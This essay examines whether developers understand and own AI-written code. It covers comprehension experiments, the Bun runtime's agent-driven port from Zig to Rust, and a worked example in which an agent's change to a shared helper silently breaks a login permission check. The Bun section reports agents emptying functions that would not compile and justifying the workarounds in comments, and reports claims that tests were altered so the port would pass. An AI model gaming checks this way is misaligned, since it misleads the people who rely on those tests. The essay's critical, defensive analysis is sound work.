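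Counting the agent separately doesn't solve the problem. The agent would then be the login code's top contributor, with 60%, and the developer would have 10%. By the Windows measure the code would still have fairly strong ownership, but the owner would be a product that the company might replace next year. When a human owner leaves, colleagues who worked on the code with her can often take over. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that when an agent both writes and repairs code, there is no such colleague.

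The number of minor contributors also becomes harder to interpret. Agents make it easy for someone from the web team to change the login code, so the number may rise. Each of these changes might be less risky than before, because an agent can read the whole directory first, or more risky, because neither the agent nor the person using it has any memory of why the lockout works as it does. The Windows results can't show which is true, because they come from developers who had to read the code themselves.

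Commit counts still show who has been directing changes to a component, and when many people outside the owning team have started to do so. To know whether the login code has an owner in the fuller sense, the payment company would need other records, such as who reviewed the last twenty changes, whether those reviewers requested revisions, and who fixed the last failure. It could also ask the named owner to explain the lockout without an agent's help.

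## Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory of the program. A programmer who has this theory can explain how the program relates to its real-world job and why each part is the way it is, and can see where a new requirement fits into the existing design.

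In one of Naur's examples, one group had built a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, the documentation and the first group's advice, but it often proposed patches where the design already offered a simple solution. The first group spotted these cases at once. Later programmers worked without the first group's help, and over the years their additions made the original design useless.

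Naur concluded that documents can't fully convey the theory of a program, because programmers can't use written rules to recognize when a new demand resembles something the program already does. Newcomers have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it. He considered a program dead once those people had left, even if it still ran.

This suggests a problem for an owner who only approves changes. Suppose an agent asked to limit password resets in the payment company's login code writes a new counter next to the one that already counts wrong passwords. Every line is correct and the tests pass. An owner with a theory of the code would see that the old counter could do both jobs, and that somebody will eventually fix a bug in one and forget the other. An owner who has only read finished changes might well approve the change.

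But Naur's argument doesn't require the owner to type the code. If the theory is separate from the text, an owner who makes the design decisions and leaves the typing to an agent could still have the theory, depending on how much of the thinking she does. Most of the experiments don't test this directly, because they measure whether people feel that the code is theirs or what they remember about it. Naur was mainly concerned with whether people can change the code sensibly.

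### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to use Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. All of them wrote Python at least weekly, and more than half had seven or more years of coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the whole solution. The rest had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

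The AI group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other group, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from their own mistakes, since the median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. If that's right, it is a problem for the owner of the login code, who most needs to find faults when customers can't log in. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

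They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
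| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last row is encouraging for an owner who doesn't write code, but it describes only two people. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who already understood this kind of programming may have asked better questions. The table therefore doesn't show that the people in the top row would have scored 86% if they had asked more questions.

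Retyping the AI's code didn't seem to help people understand it. Nine people pasted the code and nine typed it out by hand, and their quiz scores were similar. The groups are small, but the result fits Naur's view that typing isn't what matters. If a payment company requires people to write its login code, they may gain little understanding of it by retyping what an AI wrote.

Other trials suggest that the effect depends heavily on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made later unaided work worse, with the losses concentrated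 among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Here too, participants had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the Trio result as a decrease in "mastery", which is a strong word for what anyone can learn about a library in 35 minutes. None of the participants had a job that depended on Trio, and the quiz didn't ask them to write or change any code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people using a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask. That seems plausible, but their experiment didn't include agents.

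### What students remembered and what they called their own

Bergh, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured both felt ownership and memory. They recruited 59 computer science students at one Australian university, most of them fairly new to programming, and analysed the results of 55. The students had 30 minutes for three introductory exercises in C. Of the 55, 29 used ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

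Afterwards, the students answered ten questions without looking at their code, and answered them again two days later. Some questions were about programming in general, and others were about details of the solutions. The markers didn't know which group a student had been in.

| Measure | With ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
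| Recall score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Students who couldn't recall any line of their code after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |

The gap in recall scores hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT group apparently took in less during the session and then forgot at about the same rate as the others. It also spent about 16 minutes on the exercises, compared with 24 for the others. Bergh and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of spending less time from that of thinking less hard. An owner who uses an agent to save time would probably do both. A longer look at each change might be enough if the problem is time, but she may have to work something out for herself if it's effort.

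The 44.6% could largely be an honest estimate. Fifteen of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, so they had good reason to claim less of the result. But they also scored lower on a questionnaire about whether the code felt like theirs, averaging 2.92 out of 5 compared with 4.30. The experiment doesn't show whether that feeling affects how well people look after code. An owner who feels the login code isn't hers might neglect it, or she might read it more suspiciously.

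Remembering lines of code is also a poor measure of the understanding an owner needs. She can open the login file whenever she likes, but she needs to know that the lockout depends on a date helper, and what would go wrong if somebody changed the helper's units. The quiz questions about unusual cases come closer to testing this, but no student had to change the code afterwards.

### Can other developers change it?

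Borg and colleagues tested how well people could change code that others had written with or without AI in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. First, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new participants, who had to extend it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code didn't differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of their code.

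This is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance usually produces code that other people can't work with, at least for a small feature. It is much weaker evidence against Naur's argument, because everyone in the second part was new to the code. Handwritten code should have an advantage when its author returns to it, but the experiment didn't bring the authors back. The damage Naur described also built up over years of additions, and this experiment had only one round.

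The result matters most to the payment company when an owner leaves. If it also holds for code written by agents, her replacement may find the login code no harder to change than if she had written it by hand. While she is still the owner, the company also needs to know whether approving changes is enough to keep her able to make them herself.

### When the agent also writes the specification

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a course at a Latin American university that taught students to start from a specification and let an agent produce the code. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application with coding agents. The assignment asked for at least 100,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could write by hand in that time, and most pairs fell well short.

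The specifications were supposed to come first and keep the students in charge, but agents committed at least 69% of the 277. One prompt consisted only of "you can write the spec". An owner who plans to understand a specification instead of the code therefore has to check that she isn't approving an agent's specification the same way she would have approved its code.

In a survey of 33 of the students, 55% said they could not modify the code without the agent, and 58% disagreed with a statement that presumably said they could explain any part of the code to a colleague. Those who disagreed may still have been able to explain some parts. Both figures are the students' own assessments. Nobody tested whether they could change the code without the agent, so some may have underestimated their ability and others overestimated it.

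In the survey, 17 students felt responsible for the code's defects, but six of them said they couldn't modify it without the agent. In a company's records, all 17 would look like willing owners. Pinto and colleagues also compared the two members of each pair where they could. In 10 of 14 pairs, the student who had made more commits felt more ownership of the code, but those students didn't report knowing it significantly better. Directing an agent may make people feel they own code they don't understand well, which is a reason to distrust an owner's sense that the login code is hers.

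### Does reading more of the code help?

The typical student had read 30% of the agent's code before committing it. Students who had read more also tended to report knowing the code better. The correlation was +0.35, where 0 means no relationship and +1 means that ranking the students by either measure gives the same order.

This doesn't show that reading produces understanding, so a company can't assume that requiring owners to read everything would be enough. Confidence in programming had a stronger correlation with knowledge, at +0.60. A confident programmer probably finds an agent's code easier to follow, so she reads more of it, and she would also learn more than a less confident classmate from reading the same amount. Students may also have stopped reading code because they already didn't understand it.

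The +0.35 correlation is also uncertain. With 33 students, it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it is one of 36 correlations that Pinto and colleagues calculated without correcting for the number of tests. The students supplied both of the correlated figures from memory, and a student who likes to think of herself as careful could overstate both.

Reading an agent's code probably helps developers understand it. To find out how much, researchers could randomly assign some developers to read all of the code and others to read a fifth of it, then ask both groups to fix a fault in it without AI.

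### Reading closely or knowing the structure

Experienced developers disagree about how closely they need to read AI-written code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* examines blog posts from 2025. In these, Mitchell Hashimoto wants a thorough manual review, and if an agent fixes a bug in a way he can't follow, he removes the fix. He also writes documentation partly to confirm that he understands the code. Armin Ronacher similarly thinks that a developer has to know how the system behaves at any point.

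The developer Peter Steinberger admits that he doesn't read most of his code. He says he knows where the components are and how the system fits together, and that this is "usually all that's needed". Simon Willison finds an agent's changes much easier to review when he has already chosen the approach and told the agent exactly how to build it.

Naur might have had some sympathy for Steinberger, whose knowledge of the structure is closer to a theory than a memory of individual lines. Steinberger could probably tell that a second login counter was unnecessary. But he could know that the lockout calls the date helper and still miss that the helper now returns milliseconds. His method seems reasonable when users will notice and report a fault, but risky for a lockout that fails silently. It may also depend on his years of writing code by hand, which let him judge a design without reading all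 of it. A developer who starts out with agents might not be able to do the same.

The same researchers surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, mostly in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Of the 171 who regularly used coding agents, 86% thought a person should mainly or entirely make the final decision that a change is ready. Only 36% said the same about checking a change for gaps, risks and problems, and another 36% would leave that mostly or wholly to the agent.

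Many users therefore want to make the final decision themselves but leave much of the checking to the agent. One respondent warned that reading and judging an agent's work soon becomes boring, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

Respondents were more careful about work that resembled reserved code. For a familiar task that was easy to check, 34% of users preferred to work closely with the agent instead of handing the job over, compared with 78% for unfamiliar or subtle work where mistakes wouldn't be obvious and they would have to maintain the result. One respondent lets the agent write a prototype and then questions the agent until the code makes sense, much like the two developers with the highest scores in the Trio experiment. Another wants to keep doing some work alone to stay able to judge what agents produce.

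### From students to long-serving owners

None of these experiments followed an owner for even a month. The Windows study covered real components over a longer period, but it measured failures and changes, not how well people understood the code.

A long-serving owner would probably do better than the students. She already has a theory of the login code and sees the same files every week, so each change is a small addition to something she knows. She also has a strong reason to pay attention, since she'll get the call when customers can't log in. The students had a deadline and an absurd target for lines of code, and several blamed these for their lack of review.

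Other differences make her position harder. The exercises were short enough to read in full, while an agent can give her several long changes a day. Her theory can also go out of date. After two years of approving changes, she might clearly remember how the lockout worked before an agent reorganised it, and confidently explain the old version as if it were current. A two-day recall test can't detect that kind of error.

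The experiments probably apply more to the current owner's successor. The current owner may have written much of the login code before agents arrived, but her successor will be learning it for the first time, as the developers in the experiments were learning Trio. The results suggest that if the successor learns the code by approving an agent's changes, she'll understand it less well than if she had struggled with some of it herself. Naur would have her work alongside the current owner first. That takes time from both of them, and the company has to arrange it before the current owner resigns.

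A company can also test its owners directly. Once or twice a year, it could give the owner of the login code a copy with a realistic fault, such as a lockout measured in the wrong units, and ask her to find and fix the fault without an agent. She could then add a small feature and explain why it belongs where she put it. This would take perhaps half a day and would test the ability Naur cared about, whereas asking whether she feels she understands the code mostly tests her confidence.

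## Owned code on AI-written foundations: the Bun port

An owner who could find a fault planted in her login code may still know little about the code it depends on. The login code calls other code to compare text, hash passwords and open network connections, and AI agents may have written all of it. Bun is a large, well-documented example of such foundations.

Bun is a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript programs. A processor can't run these languages directly, so a runtime executes the program and supplies functions for files, networks and encryption. Bun also installs libraries, runs tests and packages programs for release. If the payment company ran its service on Bun, every line of the lockout code would depend on Bun.

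In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He says Bun is downloaded over 22 million times a month and lists Claude Code among the programs that run on it. Anthropic, which makes Claude and Claude Code, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for Anthropic and has an interest in the port looking good.

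### How one engineer directed the port

In Zig, the programmer must release each piece of memory exactly once. If she forgets, the program slowly fills the machine's memory. If she releases it too early, the program may read whatever data has replaced it, which can cause crashes or security holes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner was tired of fixing them one at a time, but he estimates that porting Bun to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

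Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over the results and tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files.

About 50 workflows then ported 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, over 11 days in May 2026. Each workflow was a loop for one kind of job, such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or repairing failed tests. Up to 64 Claude agents worked at once. Typically one agent wrote a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that some new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released memory that another library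 was still using.

Sumner mostly corrected the process instead of the code. When agents emptied functions that wouldn't compile, and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

The tests made this possible because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, over 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test passed on six platforms and he confirmed that none were being skipped.

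He reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test to get there. heise's *AI Porting* reports that critics complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both can be true, and at least one of the changes seems harmless. The original test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed it because it used less memory per level and could read the file. But an agent told to make tests pass shouldn't decide which changes are harmless.

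### How much a person read

Sumner says he read a lot of the Rust code alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. He doesn't say how much he read. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026) reports that no person approved the pull request in a formal review. That analysis relied on research agents, and michaellady has already had to withdraw one major criticism, so its details may be unreliable.

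He can't have read everything. If a careful reader covers roughly 400 lines an hour, reading the original 535,496 lines once would take about 1,340 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work. The Rust version, which had grown to about 780,000 lines by July, would take 1,950 hours. In 11 days without sleep, one person could have read about a fifth of the original.

Claude wrote the code, other Claude agents approved it piece by piece, and Sumner approved the whole port, which he and his team are responsible for. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig version also understands the Rust one, because the translation kept its structure. His argument is reasonable, and Naur might have accepted it, since the reasons for the design hadn't changed. Sumner also wrote Bun's initial version himself, whereas the participants in the comprehension experiments were mostly new to what they were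 studying.

### Defects since the merge

By July the team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the port had introduced. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code checked the result of an operation that also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the operation, but Rust leaves the matching check, including any operation inside it, out of the version that users receive. Some developers' pages therefore stopped refreshing properly, although the version built for testing still worked.

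Someone who knew the Zig code well would have seen exactly the line she expected. That knowledge would have helped her find her way around the new code, but it might have made this fault harder to notice.

Another fault came from a temporary value that was never replaced. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of as much as 2,048 and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests still passed, but some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

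Outsiders found a different kind of problem. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a function that wasn't marked unsafe but could return a reference to memory the program had already released. The proposed fix was to mark it unsafe, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). The marking wouldn't repair the function, but callers would know that they must use it safely themselves.

Soon after the merge, the Bun team addressed 36 security findings in one batch. michaellady reports that the team dropped three automatic fixes from the batch because they were faulty, including one that would have added a new memory error. It isn't clear how many of the 36 problems already existed in the Zig code.

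However, by Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. Bun now also tests its parsers around the clock with generated input, and people review the fixes that Claude proposes.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig and is openly hostile to Bun, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for the port. The question is fair, because the tests could show that the new version behaved like the old one wherever somebody had written a test, but not that either version was correct. The faults described above were in behavior that no test covered.

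### How users and other developers responded

Prisma, which hosts customers' applications, launched a public beta on the Rust version of Bun because the Zig version kept failing. In a test that read the same stored file repeatedly, the old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 reads. The new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. Database connections that used to stay stuck after a pause also recovered. Prisma found the Rust code easier to contribute to, but says people still need to review the translation and audit its unsafe parts.

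In those parts, the programmer switches off some of the compiler's checks. *slopcoding at 90k github stars* counts over 13,000 of them in about a million lines, roughly twice as many per line as Deno, another runtime written in Rust. Sumner replies in effect that most are single lines, such as a call into a C library, and that the number should fall.

Others objected to how the team carried out the port. One developer gave up Bun over its development process (Hulk in Public, *I've Given Up on Bun*). A commenter in the forum thread *rewriting bun in rust* says the sudden merge ruined contributors' open pull requests and made people's experience with the code useless. Sumner would dispute the second point, and Prisma's experience also counts against it, though Prisma is only one team. A fork called Buz still builds with Zig.

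The method may not transfer easily to other projects. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating it: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Sumner puts the cost of Bun's port at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. A company that has lost the people who understood its code does not meet the first condition, however much it spends.

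Most people who depend on the port didn't choose it. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison had to search the program file on his own computer to find evidence of the change. When the first stable release came out on 20 August, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) mentioned the new language at the end of a summary of other features.

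The program that checks Claude Code's deny rules runs on Bun, so a company that uses those rules to keep agents out of its reserved login code relies on a runtime that agents translated. No known fault in Bun has weakened the rules. But the payment company's security team has no say over changes to Bun, and would probably learn of a serious fault only from a public notice.

### Replacing a library with AI-written code

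A company can also choose to build its own code on AI-written code. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends checking libraries with OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that rates open-source projects on criteria such as testing and active maintenance. If a small library scores poorly, Anthropic suggests that the company consider having a model rewrite the functions it uses.

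Suppose the payment service uses two functions from a neglected 3,000-line library for handling text, and an agent rewrites them in 60 lines. An attacker who takes over the library author's account could then no longer reach the company's customers by publishing a harmful version that ships with the next update. The rewrite also removes 2,940 lines that an attacker might have exploited. At 400 lines an hour, an owner can read the replacement in nine minutes, which nobody could do for Bun.

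The drawback is that the 60 lines now belong to one company. When thousands of companies use a library, one of them will probably hit a rare fault and report it, and everyone gets the fix. If the payment company is the only user, the first person to find the fault may be a customer or an attacker. Tools that compare a program's libraries with lists of known flaws won't find the new code on any list. The old library may also have handled odd cases that its author learned about over the years, and an agent could leave them out because no test covers them.

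A neglected library offers less of this protection, so it makes sense to limit the advice to such libraries. But a low score doesn't always mean danger. A small library may have had no changes for three years because it is finished.

Prisma's experience with Bun shows how private code can become a burden. Before the port, Prisma kept its own patched copy of Bun, and each patch made that copy harder to maintain while helping nobody else. A 60-line replacement is much less of a burden because it doesn't have to keep up with somebody else's project, but it still needs an owner. Anthropic itself advises including older code in security scans when its authors have moved on, since that code often gets the least scrutiny. The agent's 60 lines are in a similar position from their first day, because nobody can answer questions about them unless somebody has read them and taken them over.

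### How a helper defeats a permission check

One of the two rewritten functions prepares user names for comparison. The agent puts it in a new directory called `shared`, which no line in CODEOWNERS mentions, so the general developers team owns it. A person then writes a short permission check in the reserved login directory:

```ts
// login/permissions.ts (written by a person, reserved)
export function mayOpen(user: string, owner: string) {
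  return normaliseName(user) === normaliseName(owner);
}

// shared/names.ts (written by an agent, not reserved)
export function normaliseName(name: string) {
  return name.trim().toLowerCase();
}
```

The helper removes leading and trailing spaces and converts capitals to lowercase, so a customer who types "José" can open the account that belongs to "josé", but a different customer, "jose", can't.

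Some months later, the support staff want their search page to find José when they type "Jose". The web team gives the job to an agent, which changes one line of the helper:

```ts
return name.trim().toLowerCase()
  .normalize("NFD").replace(/\p{M}/gu, "");
```

The new part separates each accent from its letter and deletes the accent. Search now works as the staff wanted. But `mayOpen("jose", "josé")` now returns true, so one customer can open the other's account.

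Every safeguard based on file names worked as designed. The deny rule on `login/` didn't apply, and GitHub didn't request a review from the security team, because neither tool checks whether reserved code calls the changed file. The developer who approved the change saw a sensible improvement to search. NIST's dependency clause wouldn't have helped either, since it covers software that relies on a critical component, not the code that component relies on.

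Bun's port had a fault of this type. An old helper ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, and the port replaced it with a library function that crashes the whole program when that byte is present. A crash at least gets reported, but the permission check produces no error when it lets in the wrong customer, and that customer may not complain.

### What the owner has to know about the helper

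The owner of the permission check needs to know what the helper guarantees, but she doesn't need to remember how it removes spaces. Her check is safe only if the helper always keeps different customers' names different, while the search page works better when similar names match. The agent broke the check despite following its instructions in full, because nobody had written down the check's requirement.

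She also needs to know how the helper fails. If it returns empty text for names it can't process, any two customers with such names would look identical, and each could open the other's account. The helper should stop with an error instead, and the check should refuse access when it does.

The helper also depends on the runtime's rules for changing case and separating accents. Sumner mentions that his team made Bun smaller partly by removing unused data from ICU, a library that holds such rules. There is no sign that this changed how names compare, but a runtime update could change the helper's results without any change to the company's code.

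### What tests, account numbers and a larger reservation would catch

One useful test runs the helper on every existing user name and fails if two accounts get the same result. This would have caught the change to accents even if nobody had thought of accents, provided that the two accounts already existed. It can't cover new customers, so the sign-up page should also refuse a name whose result is already taken. The test has to run whenever the helper, the runtime or the login code changes.

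The team could instead assign each customer a permanent account number and have the check compare those numbers, so that it no longer depends on how names are compared. The login page would still have to turn a typed name into a number, so a bad change to the helper might make the page look up the wrong account. Usually the password wouldn't match, and José would complain that he couldn't log in, which is much better than a stranger reading his account.

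Or the team could extend the reservation by adding `shared/names.ts` to CODEOWNERS under the security team. A reviewer who knows about the permission check would probably object to the new line, but one in a hurry might approve it as a change to search. To rely less on memory, an automatic check could follow the imports from each reserved directory and request the security team's approval whenever an imported file changes. The list of imported files can become long, and it covers only the company's own code.

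| What changes | Test on existing names | Account numbers in the check | Security team owns the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper removes accents | Caught if two existing names now match | Harmless to the check | Caught if the reviewer sees the risk |
| The helper returns empty text after an error | Caught if it affects two existing names | Harmless to the check | Caught if the reviewer considers errors |
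| A runtime update changes how letters compare | Caught if the test runs on the new version and two names match | Harmless to the check | Missed |
| An agent breaks the code that links a login to an account number | Missed | Dangerous | Missed unless the team reserves that code too |

The bottom row shows the drawback of using account numbers. The check no longer depends on the text helper, but it now depends on the code that determines which number belongs to the logged-in user. This is probably a good trade, because that code has one purpose and the web team has no reason to adjust it for a search page. It belongs in the login directory, where the security team reviews it.

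For the payment company, account numbers are the most useful change, and the test on existing names is also easy to add. If the check must compare names, the security team can copy the old one-line helper into `login/` so that the web team can freely change the other copy. Duplicating the code is reasonable here, though programmers usually avoid it, because the two copies have different jobs and the security team would rather maintain one extra line than review every improvement to search.
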